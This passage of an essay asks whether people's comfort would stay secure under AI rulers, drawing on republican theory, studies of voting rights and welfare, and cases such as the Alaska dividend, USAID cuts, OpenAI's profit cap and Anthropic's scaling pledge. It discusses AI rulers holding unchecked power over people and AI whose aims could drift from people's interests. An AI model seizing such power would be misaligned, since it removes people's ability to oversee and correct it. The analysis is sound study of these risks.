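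Kolodny also accuses republicans of worrying about what happens in imaginary worlds instead of the actual one. Pettit answers that a ruler who could switch off the food supply today has an actual power, and people have reason to object to it however unlikely he is to use it. But he thinks the possibility that someone might acquire such a switch in fifty years should worry people only to the extent that it is probable.

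Pettit's distinction is sound, but it does not show that the power is a serious wrong if the ruler never uses it. Kolodny may be right about what people should resent, but his remedy would not make their comfort more secure. A ruler who treated everyone as an equal would resolve the complaint about rank, yet everyone would still depend on him to keep doing so. Comfort that depends on a ruler's will is not guaranteed, whether or not the dependence wrongs anyone.

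### The author of a rule nobody can change

Suppose a benevolent ruler, without giving his subjects any say, writes a rule that secures everyone's comfort and makes it impossible for anyone, including himself, to change. On Pettit's definition, he dominated his subjects while he was deciding what to write, because he could have written anything. Once he can no longer change the rule, he has no more power to stop provision than they do, so he no longer dominates them in this respect. Likewise, the colonists would have had no reason to worry about their last penny if Parliament had been unable to take more than one.

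This holds only if the author has given up every way of getting around the rule, such as interpreting it or retraining the machines that enforce it. If someone else has these powers, people just have a different master.

Lovett and Pettit report that republicans disagree about who must control power for it not to be dominating. Some think the person subject to the power must control it, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by laws or allies. On the stricter view, people who cannot amend a benevolent rule lack the control they need, but it is hard to say who dominates them if nobody, including its author, can change the rule.

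The choices of the person who wrote the rule also outlast his power. Pettit suggests that people who lose out under a public decision should have good reason to put it down to bad luck, not the authorities' ill will. Someone left out of the rule from spite could not see her exclusion that way, even after the person who wrote it had died. The rule would guarantee comfort to those it covered, but not to her, and nobody would have the power to give her the same guarantee.

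Sparrow considers the related case of an AI ruler that is certain never to want to harm people. He thinks it would still dominate them if it could harm them should it want to. In his view, they would be free only if it could not act against them, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Pettit similarly counts an inner obstacle as a real check only if it is disabling, as a phobia is. How secure people's comfort is depends on whether anything could change the AI's aims. If nothing could, people would be as well protected as they would be by an unbreakable rule. If the AI or its developers could change those aims, its constancy so far would only be a reason to expect more of it. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose fixed limits on a superintelligence, and warns that if someone did, its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from the people's own idea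 of them.

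## Does what people receive depend on what they can withhold?

Pettit's complaint holds even if a ruler never cuts anyone off. People who mainly want to stay fed and housed also need to know how likely a ruler is to cut them off. If their comfort has depended on leverage, a group should receive more when it gains the power to withhold something and less when it loses that power, even if its rulers' feelings toward the group stay the same.

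Comparisons between countries give mixed results. Some economists have found that democratisation raises government spending, while others have found that democracies and autocracies hardly differ in policy, as Fujiwara (2015) notes in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*. Democracies also differ from dictatorships in wealth and history, which makes the effect of voting power hard to isolate. Better evidence comes from places where voting power shifted abruptly while little else changed.

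### Votes gained

American women won the vote at different times in different states, and 29 of the 48 states had given them at least some voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote nationwide in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) compared the dates of these laws with changes in spending and child deaths. After a state passed such a law, its legislators immediately began voting differently, and local spending on public health jumped. The money paid for door-to-door campaigns promoting household hygiene, such as boiling milk and washing hands. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

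The size of the jump in spending is uncertain. The article *It's Susan B. Anthony Day. Here's how women's suffrage changed the world* puts it at about 35%, whereas an early draft of Miller's study, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), put it at about 20%. The draft also reports several checks on the main result. Child deaths did not start falling faster just before the laws passed. Only deaths from leading infectious diseases of childhood, such as diphtheria and diarrhoea, fell in response. The effect was also similar in states that chose women's suffrage and in states on which the amendment imposed it, which matters because states that chose it might have been growing more concerned about children anyway.

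Politicians responded to women's suffrage before anyone knew how women would vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave more than $1 million a year to the health of mothers and babies. A historian whom Miller quotes thought the main force behind it was fear of punishment at the polls. Congress let the programme lapse in 1929. By then it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc, and some historians link the lapse to this.

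The children who survived had no leverage of their own, but women's suffrage gave their mothers some. Legislators were presumably about as fond of children in 1918 as in 1922, so v, the value they put on children's comfort, can't explain the sudden change. But child mortality was falling rapidly for many reasons, and the draft attributes only about a tenth of the decline between 1900 and 1930 to suffrage.

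The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the literacy tests that officials in seven southern states had used to keep Black citizens from registering. Black registration in those states rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) investigated whether state money shifted toward the places where the new voters lived. They compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations, before and after the Act, in the seven states and in four southern states that had not used the tests. The four states show roughly how money would have moved without the change.

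In the decade and a half after literacy tests for voting ended, counties in the states that had used them received about 5% more state money per person for every ten percentage points of Black population. The average county in those states gained 12.4%. Nearly three-quarters of state transfers to southern local governments paid for education.

The South had no Black governors in this period and few Black state legislators, so the change came mostly from white politicians. George Wallace of Alabama promised permanent segregation when he became governor in 1963, but in 1971 he declared that the state belonged to Black and white alike. Wallace may have had a change of heart, but some of his colleagues kept up their segregationist talk in public while quietly providing better services to Black neighbourhoods, because they needed Black votes.

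Cascio and Washington concede that county figures can't prove the money reached Black residents, though more Black teenagers enrolled in school in the same places. The study measures how states divided their money among counties, so it also doesn't show how much they would have spent on people no politician needed.

Brazil comes closest to an experiment, because its government gave poor people more voting power almost by accident. Until the mid-1990s Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, although 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998 a voter in the state of São Paulo had to pick one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Officials discarded many blank or faulty ballots. The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a telephone-style keypad that showed the candidate's photograph before the voter confirmed the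 choice. The authority mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the machine's chief designer called the fall in wasted votes a surprise.

Brazil had too few voting machines for every town in 1998, so only towns with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. Towns just above that line were otherwise much like those just below it, so Fujiwara could isolate the machines' effect by comparing the two groups. The machines raised the share of ballots that counted by 15–18 percentage points in towns with high illiteracy and by 9–11 points in the others. In effect, they gave the vote to about a tenth of Brazil's electorate, mostly poorly educated people.

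Fujiwara then compared states, because state governments help pay for public health care. Suppose 80% of voters in one state lived in large towns and 30% in another. The first state gained more effective voters in 1998, when only large towns had voting machines. In 2002 every town had them, so 70% of voters in the second state switched to machines and only 20% in the first. If the new votes mattered, health spending should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. State spending followed this pattern, which few other causes could produce.

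The change raised health spending by 34% over eight years. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share who made at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points. Low-weight births among them fell by half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%. More educated mothers, who were more likely to use private doctors, saw neither improvement.

Part of this effect may have come from cleaner elections. *Free or fair elections?* finds that the machines prevented people from adding false votes during the count, though they made it relatively more attractive to vote more than once. Honest counting would also have increased poor people's leverage, so the source of the effect matters more for Brazilian history than for the value of a guarantee.

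Federal law entitled every Brazilian to free health care both before and after the voting machines arrived, but poor mothers received more care once more of their votes counted. This is strong evidence against relying on a written entitlement alone. It is weaker evidence about people with no leverage, because Brazil's poor still worked and paid taxes, and most of them could already cast valid votes.

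### Votes lost

People under AI rulers would be losing leverage, and the closest precedent in these studies is what happened to Black southerners after the Civil War. They had real political power for a time, and in 1868 they held 74 of the 128 seats in South Carolina's legislature. Between 1870 and 1910, eleven southern states passed poll taxes, literacy tests and other restrictions to keep Black citizens from voting. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different voting laws.

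Poll taxes and literacy tests each cut turnout by 8–22%. Disenfranchisement reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23% but had no significant effect on the number in white schools. Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income through worse services and other discrimination, and that landowners gained about 12%.

Margo (1990), in *The Political Economy of Segregated Schools*, tracked school spending in Louisiana, where a new registration law reduced the number of Black voters by 90%. In 1896 the state's schools spent 40 cents on each Black pupil for every dollar they spent on a white one. By 1902 they spent 30 cents, although the total budget per pupil had risen slightly. When budgets later grew substantially, nearly all the new money went to white schools.

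Black pupils in Mississippi were also excluded from the growth in school spending. Between 1890 and 1910, real spending fell by $1.60 per Black pupil and rose by $9.26 per white pupil. Margo calculates that money taken from Black schools accounts for only about a fifth of the white gain. Most of the rest was additional money, and many white parents had opposed raising more when they would have had to share it equally.

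People who lost their leverage to AI might likewise keep much of what they had and miss nearly everything that came later. That could still fit Scott Alexander's arithmetic, but people who needed a treatment invented later might not get it.

Still, 30 cents on the dollar is well above zero, and Black voters could do almost nothing to defend it. Goodwill and law may each explain some of this spending. During Reconstruction, when federal troops occupied the South after the Civil War, states had become obliged to educate everyone, and white politicians never fully undid this. But landowners still needed farm workers, who could move away if conditions became bad enough, and the Black population of disenfranchised counties did fall by about 4%. Black southerners had lost their votes but kept some leverage through their labour. The gap in school spending began to close only in the 1940s, after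 a concerted legal campaign.

### What autocrats pay for

Rulers who never face a free election often provide welfare. *The Autocratic Welfare State* (Knutsen and Rasmussen, 2018) covers 140 countries, with records going back to the 1880s, and finds autocracies no less likely than democracies to have old-age pensions. This is good evidence that people can receive welfare without being able to vote their rulers out.

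However, *The authoritarian welfare state and the historical emergence of old-age pensions*, a dissertation on countries' first pension programmes, finds that democracies covered a larger share of people but that other regimes paid more generous benefits. A ruler who was buying support would likewise pay a few people well. Knutsen and Rasmussen argue that autocrats give pensions to groups whose support they need to stay in power. A pension is a more believable promise than a one-off payment because withdrawing it would anger those supporters. The autocrats' pensions also lowered the chance that their regimes would collapse.

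Soldiers and officials got their pensions because they could have turned against the regime. A ruler with robot soldiers and automated ministries wouldn't need even them, which is discouraging for most people under AI rulers.

Michael Albertus, Sofia Fenner and Dan Slater argue in *Coercive Distribution* (2018) that autocrats also provide for people in order to control them. A regime that breaks up large estates, for example, ruins landlords who might have opposed it. The farmers who receive the land may then rely on the state for credit, seed and secure title, and risk losing all three if they cause trouble. This kind of provision weakens the leverage of the people who receive it. A ruler who could already count on everyone's obedience would not need to secure it this way, so AI might remove this motive along with the others, at a point when people already depended on the state.

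Fear of revolution has also led governments to expand welfare, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) examined how governments responded after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia. They measured the threat in each country partly by representation at the 1919 meeting that founded the Communist International, an organisation for spreading revolution. Countries that faced a greater threat expanded social policy more, and some of the differences lasted for decades.

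The main case is Norway, where politicians made concessions in the years just after the First World War because they thought revolution had become more likely. After the fear faded, people kept at least some of what they had won, which is encouraging. But many of them could also vote and strike, so habit alone is unlikely to explain why the policies survived.

### Oil wealth, Kuwait and Norway

Governments funded by oil come closest to rulers who don't need their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending make people less inclined to demand a say in government, and that oil money pays for repression.

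Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Many oil-rich autocracies might have been autocracies even without oil. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen later argued that the damage began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies and began collecting most of its profits. If they are right, who collects the income from AI matters a great deal.

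Evidence on accountability is an imperfect guide to comfort. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa by income per person, yet most of its people remained poor. But in Kuwait, where oil has usually supplied around nine-tenths of government revenue, citizens pay no income tax, use free public schools and hospitals, and mostly work for the state.

Kuwait is evidence against the claim that people live comfortably because their rulers need their labour. Only about a third of its residents are citizens. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies but receive far fewer benefits. If benefits depended on whose labour rulers needed, foreigners would get more and citizens less.

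Kuwaiti citizens have other kinds of leverage, since they staff the ministries and could endanger the ruling family if they turned against it. In January 2011, when an uprising drove out Tunisia's president, the Kuwaiti government announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and more than a year of free basic food. Officially, the gift marked two national anniversaries. Fear of unrest would have led to the same announcement, so we can't tell from the gift which motive mattered more.

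Kuwait's citizens also elected the strongest parliament in the Gulf, until the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. The state kept paying salaries and running clinics, so citizens did not lose their comfort when they lost their parliament. But within about a year the government had revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying a citizen. Benefits in Kuwait depend on citizenship, so these people had to wait for the government to decide which ones they could keep. A ruler who has promised benefits to "every citizen" can spend less without breaking the promise by reducing the number of citizens.

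All Norwegian adults could vote from 1913, and the country introduced a comprehensive national insurance scheme in 1967, before it discovered its first large oil field in 1969. Oil did not make its governments less democratic or less generous. They put the oil income into a state fund, and under a rule adopted in 2001 they may spend roughly the fund's expected yearly return, now set at 3% of its value.

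Norway's example supports Paul Christiano's argument that voters can own or tax the source of wealth and live on the proceeds. It is the best evidence that a government can get a huge income from something other than its people's labour and still look after them. But most Norwegians also work and pay substantial taxes, and they can vote a government out. Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, which suggests that people should secure control over AI's profits before those profits become large. Its example can't show what would happen if a Norwegian government no longer had to win elections.

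### People who produce nothing

Trammell and Ho cite the payments that rich democracies make to pensioners and disabled people. These payments are a serious counterexample to the view that people are provided for only while the economy needs them. How much they should reassure people who might lose all their leverage depends on what protects pensioners and disabled people now.

Pensioners vote, usually in larger numbers than young people do, so a politician who cuts pensions risks losing office. This protection would disappear along with meaningful elections.

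Support for children and for people too disabled to campaign for themselves owes more to their relatives. Miller found, for example, that children gained when their mothers could vote. But a mother without a vote, a wage or any other leverage could only plead for her child. Rulers would care about their own relatives, and perhaps their friends' relatives, but those are very few people.

Taxpayers also expect to need help themselves. Almost everyone hopes to grow old, and anyone can have an accident, so a worker who supports pensions is partly buying insurance. Secure rulers would not have this reason to support a safety net, especially if medicine kept them young. Members of a ruling group who feared expulsion might want one for outsiders in case they became outsiders themselves, but this motive would weaken as their position became safer.

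That leaves norms, including the belief that a decent society does not let helpless people starve. Of the four protections, only norms could influence a ruler who needed nobody and feared nothing.

| Protection | Who benefits most now | Whether it would survive a total loss of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Their own votes | Pensioners | No |
| Relatives | Children, severely disabled people | Only for rulers' own families and friends |
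| The expectation of needing help | Old, sick and unemployed people | Only while rulers fear losing their position |
| Norms | Anyone whom the norms include | Possibly, if rulers keep them |

It is easiest to see how much norms matter where other protections are weakest. Poor people in distant countries cannot vote in rich ones, seldom have influential relatives there, and live in conditions few rich taxpayers expect to face. Rich countries give them less than half a percent of national income in aid, while spending several percent on pensions for their own citizens. They have recently cut that aid, and some of it also serves their own trade or military interests. By this rough test, norms explain only a small part of what governments spend on people who can't work.

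By Alexander's arithmetic, a small share of rulers' wealth might be enough if AI made them enormously rich. If wealth grew 100-fold and rulers gave people without leverage 0.3% of their resources, about the share rich countries give as aid, those people would receive the equivalent of 30% of all the wealth that exists today. With 1,000-fold growth, they would receive three times today's wealth. Alexander and Herd could therefore be right about the outcome even if leverage explains most of what governments provide now. But rulers would have to keep giving a steady share as they grew richer, which the white taxpayers of Mississippi did not do when school budgets grew.

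### How much leverage explains

In the studies of voting, gaining or losing votes changed what people received by roughly a tenth to a third. The Voting Rights Act raised state transfers by 12.4% in the average affected county, the voting machines raised Brazilian health spending by 34%, and disenfranchisement cut teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23%. These effects are large for a change in a single kind of leverage, but two-thirds or more of what people received did not depend on the votes in question.

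This remainder may not all be goodwill, because one kind of leverage can stand in for another. Suppose that comfort costs a ruler 20 a year. If the ruler ended the provision, it would expect to lose 30 from strikes, 10 from angry voters and 15 from unrest, and it values people's comfort at 5. Taking away the vote reduces its total expected loss from 60 to 50, so it still pays. Someone who saw only this change might conclude that people's comfort was secure without leverage. But if AI then ended the threat of strikes and unrest, only the 5 would be left and the provision would stop.

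If the ruler instead valued people's comfort at 25, taking away the vote would again change nothing, but the provision would also survive the loss of all their other leverage. Evidence from partial losses can't distinguish between these two rulers, and all the losses so far have been partial. Disenfranchised Black southerners still worked, and Kuwaitis without a parliament could still riot.

The record shows fairly clearly that leverage affects who receives benefits and who shares in growth. Autocrats gave pensions to a narrower group than democracies did, and Louisiana's Black pupils got almost nothing from the state's growing school budgets. People who lose one kind of leverage usually still receive something, but nobody has measured how much they would receive if they lost all of it. Foreign aid suggests that under human rulers the amount would be small but probably above zero. There is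 no comparable evidence about AI rulers, because every ruler in these studies was human.

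## How promises to people who cannot enforce them have fared

Governments could change most of the payments in these comparisons whenever they liked. A promise might make it harder for a ruler to stop paying, because breaking it in public causes at least some embarrassment. Past promises can test this if we distinguish those the recipients could enforce, through a court or an election, from those that only an outsider, or nobody, could enforce.

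### Rights in constitutions

In *Rights without Resources* (2017), the law professors Chilton and Versteeg report that by 2012, 81% of the world's constitutions promised a right to education and 71% protected access to health care. They tested whether governments spent more on schools and health care after adopting these rights, using constitutional records from 196 countries and data on government budgets. They ran several kinds of statistical test, and none showed that adopting the rights led to a significant or meaningfully large rise in spending.

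Governments choose whether to adopt rights, which complicates the result. If the governments that adopted them were already planning to spend more, the rights should have looked more effective than they were, so finding no effect is stronger evidence that they did little. But some governments may adopt rights because they can't afford services, which would hide a real benefit. An average could also hide a benefit in a few countries where judges enforce the rights strictly. *Constitutional law meets comparative politics* addresses this last possibility by comparing how far courts in different countries protect welfare rights, and finds no correlation with the welfare people receive.

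Many people still expect better constitutional wording to bring better public services. In Chile, commentators and politicians have long blamed inequality partly on the constitution's limited social rights, but Chilton, Eyzaguirre and Versteeg dispute this in *Social rights scapegoating*. Even where a right exists, legislators have to vote each year for the money to pay teachers and nurses, and in a democracy they answer to voters whether or not the constitution includes the right. Poor mothers in Brazil, for example, already had a legal right to free care, but they received more of it once more of their votes counted.

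### The Alaska dividend

Alaska made a more specific promise, to pay its residents cash. In 1976 its voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Permanent Fund, which saves part of the state's oil income. The amendment sends the fund's earnings to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law", according to the Anchorage Daily News (2017). The legislature later set a formula by law for paying residents a yearly dividend from those earnings, and the state followed it for more than three decades.

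In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, legislators again set aside the amount the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, so each recipient got $1,022. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the veto by far his most difficult decision as governor, but said it was necessary to preserve future dividends.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the fund to make nearly $1.4 billion available for dividends despite the veto (Bohrer 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*). Alaska's constitution generally forbids the legislature to reserve state income for a particular purpose in advance. The plaintiffs said that the 1976 amendment had made an exception for the fund's earnings, so the dividend should be paid automatically and no governor could veto it.

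In August 2017, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the amendment made no such exception for the dividend. Legislators therefore have to approve it each year like any other spending, and the governor can veto it, according to Justia's summary of *Wielechowski v. Alaska* (2017). The formula was still law, but it no longer determined how much people received. Wielechowski then proposed putting the formula into the constitution, which would need the legislature's approval and a public vote.

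Alaskans have received a dividend every year since, but legislators now set the amount in the ordinary budget, below what the old formula would give. Walker withdrew from the 2018 election for governor. Mike Dunleavy won it after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature did not agree to it. Voters did not get the formula back, but they are probably why the payment never stopped, since no politician in Alaska would want to be known for abolishing it.

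Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend is a discouraging precedent for people without votes. Some of them receive it, notably children, but children have parents who vote. The state denies it to people who spent the qualifying year in prison for a felony, and few politicians lose office for neglecting prisoners. The legislature's original 1980 plan would also have paid newcomers less, since it gave residents more for each year they had lived in the state. Long-standing residents could outvote newcomers, but the US Supreme Court, whose judges did not depend on Alaskan voters, struck the plan down in 1982.

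### The trust accounts of Native Americans

A trust imposes a stricter duty than a budget law does, because a trustee must manage property for its owner's benefit and account for every payment. From 1887 the US government divided many reservations into plots for individual Native Americans and kept the land in trust. It leased plots for grazing, logging and drilling, and owed the proceeds to the owners. The owners had little political power, since many became citizens only in 1924 and some states kept them from voting for decades after that.

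In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, sued the government on behalf of some 300,000 account holders, claiming that it had failed to collect the income from their land and pay it out (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Management of Tribal Trust Funds*). *Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (Murphy 2007) reports that after eleven years of litigation, the Department of the Interior still had not supplied enough data to show whether it had paid people correctly. In August 2008 a judge awarded the account holders $455.6 million, or about $1,500 each (Murphy 2008, *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation*). An appeals court overturned the award the next year.

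The two sides settled in December 2009. The government agreed to put $1.4 billion into a fund for the account holders, spend $2 billion buying back plots that inheritance had split into tiny shares, and set up a scholarship fund of up to $60 million. Each account holder would get at least $1,000. The National Library of Medicine's *2009* describes the settlement as far below the billions the plaintiffs said Native Americans were owed. One reason to accept was that many account holders were old and would not have lived to see a better offer.

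Goodwill and politics also contributed to the settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. settles Indian trust account lawsuit* reported that Barack Obama had heard about the case as a candidate and told his cabinet to settle it when he became president. Congress then took a year to authorise the money, and Cobell died in 2011, before the settlement was final. It became final only in November 2012, sixteen years after the suit began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012).

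The account holders had a recognised legal right, capable lawyers and a court that took their side, but they recovered only part of what they claimed. One obstacle was that the debtor kept the records they needed to prove what they were owed. People under a comfort guarantee would face the same difficulty if the ruler's own machines recorded what they had received.

### The end of USAID

Millions of the world's poor came to depend on American aid, though nobody had formally promised them that it would continue. People with HIV, for instance, need drugs every day for life. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), founded in 1961, paid for much of this treatment, and the patients abroad could not vote in American elections. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes. It said that USAID had misspent billions and had "little to show since the end of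 the Cold War", as WHYY's *Study* reported.

James Macinko, a health researcher who studied the cuts, estimated that taxpayers contributed an average of only 18 cents a day to the programmes, or about $66 a year.

Macinko and his colleagues estimated the consequences of the USAID funding cancellations in *The Lancet* in July 2025. Using data from 133 countries for 2001–2021, they estimated that USAID's funding had saved 91 million lives. They then projected deaths to 2030 with funding at its 2023 level and with the cancellations. In the projection, the cancellations led to more than 14 million additional deaths, including over 4.5 million among children under five, according to the UCLA Fielding School of Public Health.

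A February 2026 study in *The Lancet Global Health* covered aid from all donors to 93 countries. Between 2002 and 2021, countries with higher levels of aid had 23% lower death rates overall and 39% fewer deaths among young children, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. The researchers projected 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if recent trends continue, and up to 23 million if donors cut much more deeply, Madison365 reported. Devex compares two estimates of deaths from the American cuts. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, expects 1.6 million a year if funding does not recover. Brooke Nichols, a professor of global health at Boston University, estimates that cuts to USAID's health programmes alone had already killed more than 787,000 people.

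All of these figures come from models, because nobody can count the people who would have lived if the money had continued. Countries that received more aid may also have been improving their own hospitals, so the models may overstate aid's effect. Other donors or the countries themselves may replace part of the lost money. The projection of 14 million for one agency is also larger than the 9.4 million for all donors, which shows how much the estimates depend on the method and the depth of the cuts. But even a tenth of 9.4 million would be almost a million deaths.

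Aid organisations that lost money could go to court because they had contracts. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court left in place an order that the government pay them for work they had already done. Patients had no contract and could not sue for next year's medicine.

Scott Alexander's arithmetic relies on low cost, and the USAID case is a warning against doing so. In the provision condition, c was tiny, but the administration put an even lower value, v, on most of the programmes. Many taxpayers may have thought the lives worth 18 cents a day, but they could not decide individually whether to pay. The government kept some programmes, so some aid continued even though the recipients had no leverage.

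### OpenAI's profit cap

AI developers have made promises about a future in which they might become extremely rich or powerful. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but limited their profits. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise that much while serving its mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower caps for later investors and said it might update the arrangement as the world changed.

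An investor who put in $10 million could have taken out at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits had reached $5 billion, the other $4 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. The cap was a promise about the extreme case in which AI produced a large part of the world's wealth, and it made no difference if OpenAI did only moderately well.

The promise seems to have weakened before it ended. According to 2023 news reports collected in the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

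In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap. Its investors, employees and nonprofit now hold ordinary shares and gain in proportion to them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) said the new structure was simpler, let the company keep advancing its technology and gave the nonprofit a great deal of money without having to wait for AGI. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion. That was roughly 26% of the company, since Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025).

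The Foundation is now assured a share of OpenAI's value if the company does moderately well, but it gave up most of what it would have received if the company became extraordinarily valuable. Suppose that OpenAI eventually became worth 100 times as much, or $50 trillion, and that the caps would have limited everyone else to $2 trillion in total. The nonprofit would have received $48 trillion under the old terms. With 26% of the shares, it would have $13 trillion. That is still an immense sum, and OpenAI might never become so valuable without the investors whom the cap deterred. But the people who would most need the money, those without work or power in a world that AI had made rich, had no say in the change.

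They would also depend on how the Foundation chose to spend its money. It has initially committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks, which may do a lot of good but doesn't give anyone an income. If it divided its whole $130 billion among the world's 8 billion people, each would get about $16.

OpenAI had also planned for the nonprofit to give up control of the company, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after questions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf. Taylor says talks with them lasted nearly a year and led to several changes. The restructuring therefore preserved the nonprofit's control, which officials with legal power had taken an interest in, but removed the profit cap.

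### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability in the company's models to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities outpace its safeguards. A new version in February 2026 dropped this requirement.

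Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Politicians had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add the company's argument that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

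How much of a promise Anthropic broke is debatable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

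Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says their cost was reasonable. But it dropped its promise about what it would do later, when keeping that promise might mean losing a race. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. AI rulers who were merely free to keep people comfortable would likewise not be bound to do so. A later update that month let a trust whose members hold no shares in the company request outside reviews of its risk reports, a small step towards a check that the company doesn't control.

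### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee the process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of these commitments concerns income or welfare, but the accord shows what sort of promise powerful companies and a government currently choose to make.

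The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Its text bases the commitments on each company's responsibility to develop its technology safely and earn the public's trust, and leaves open that laws might follow. Trump stressed the race with China, which he expected to have only one winner. Asked why the rules were not tougher, he replied that the chief executives "love" America, according to the Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

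In December the White House announced deadlines for the companies that signed the AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet these dates, but nobody can penalise those that miss them.

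### Promises that lasted

Some promises to powerless people have lasted for generations. Irene Triplett, a disabled woman in a North Carolina nursing home, received about $73 a month from the US government because her father had fought for the Union in the Civil War. She received it until she died in 2020, 155 years after the war ended. Union veterans won their pensions when there were enough of them to swing elections, and the payments continued after they lost that power. By the end, stopping the payments would have meant changing the law and facing public anger to save $73 a month.

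The Hospital of St Cross in Winchester, England, is an almshouse that a bishop founded in the 1130s. It still houses elderly people and gives bread and beer to travellers who ask. Its founder gave it property, so it did not need a new decision from a ruler every year to survive. But in the nineteenth century its master, the Earl of Guilford, kept much of its income for himself while the small customary doles continued. The attorney general sued, and the court ruled against the earl in 1853. Henry VIII's government closed many other English hospitals or seized their property, so St Cross shows only that such a promise can last.

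| Promise or provision | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights to health and education | Courts in some countries, voters in democracies | Spending did not measurably rise |
| Alaska dividend | Voters, but not courts | A governor halved it, and the state still pays a reduced sum |
| Native Americans' trust accounts | Courts | Account holders got part of their claim after 16 years |
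| USAID programmes | Contractors, for past work only | The government cancelled 83% of them |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Two state attorneys general, in part | OpenAI removed the cap but kept nonprofit control |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Nobody outside the company | Anthropic dropped it but kept existing safeguards |
| Civil War pensions | Voters at first, later the courts | The government paid the last one until 2020 |
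| St Cross almshouse | Attorney general and courts | It survived a master who took its income |

Courts did most for people who were already owed a definite sum. Aid contractors recovered payment for finished work, and Native American account holders recovered something for past mismanagement. Neither result required the government to provide anything new, and Alaska's supreme court refused to protect future dividends. A guarantee of comfort consists almost entirely of future payments, so it would need stronger legal protection than any of these people had.

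Outside parties helped when the promiser could neither dismiss them nor pay them off. Alaskan voters could not remove the federal judges who protected newcomers, and OpenAI could not remove the attorneys general. People under AI rulers would need an equally independent enforcer, whether human or AI. No such enforcer could exist if a ruler controlled every court, police force and data centre.

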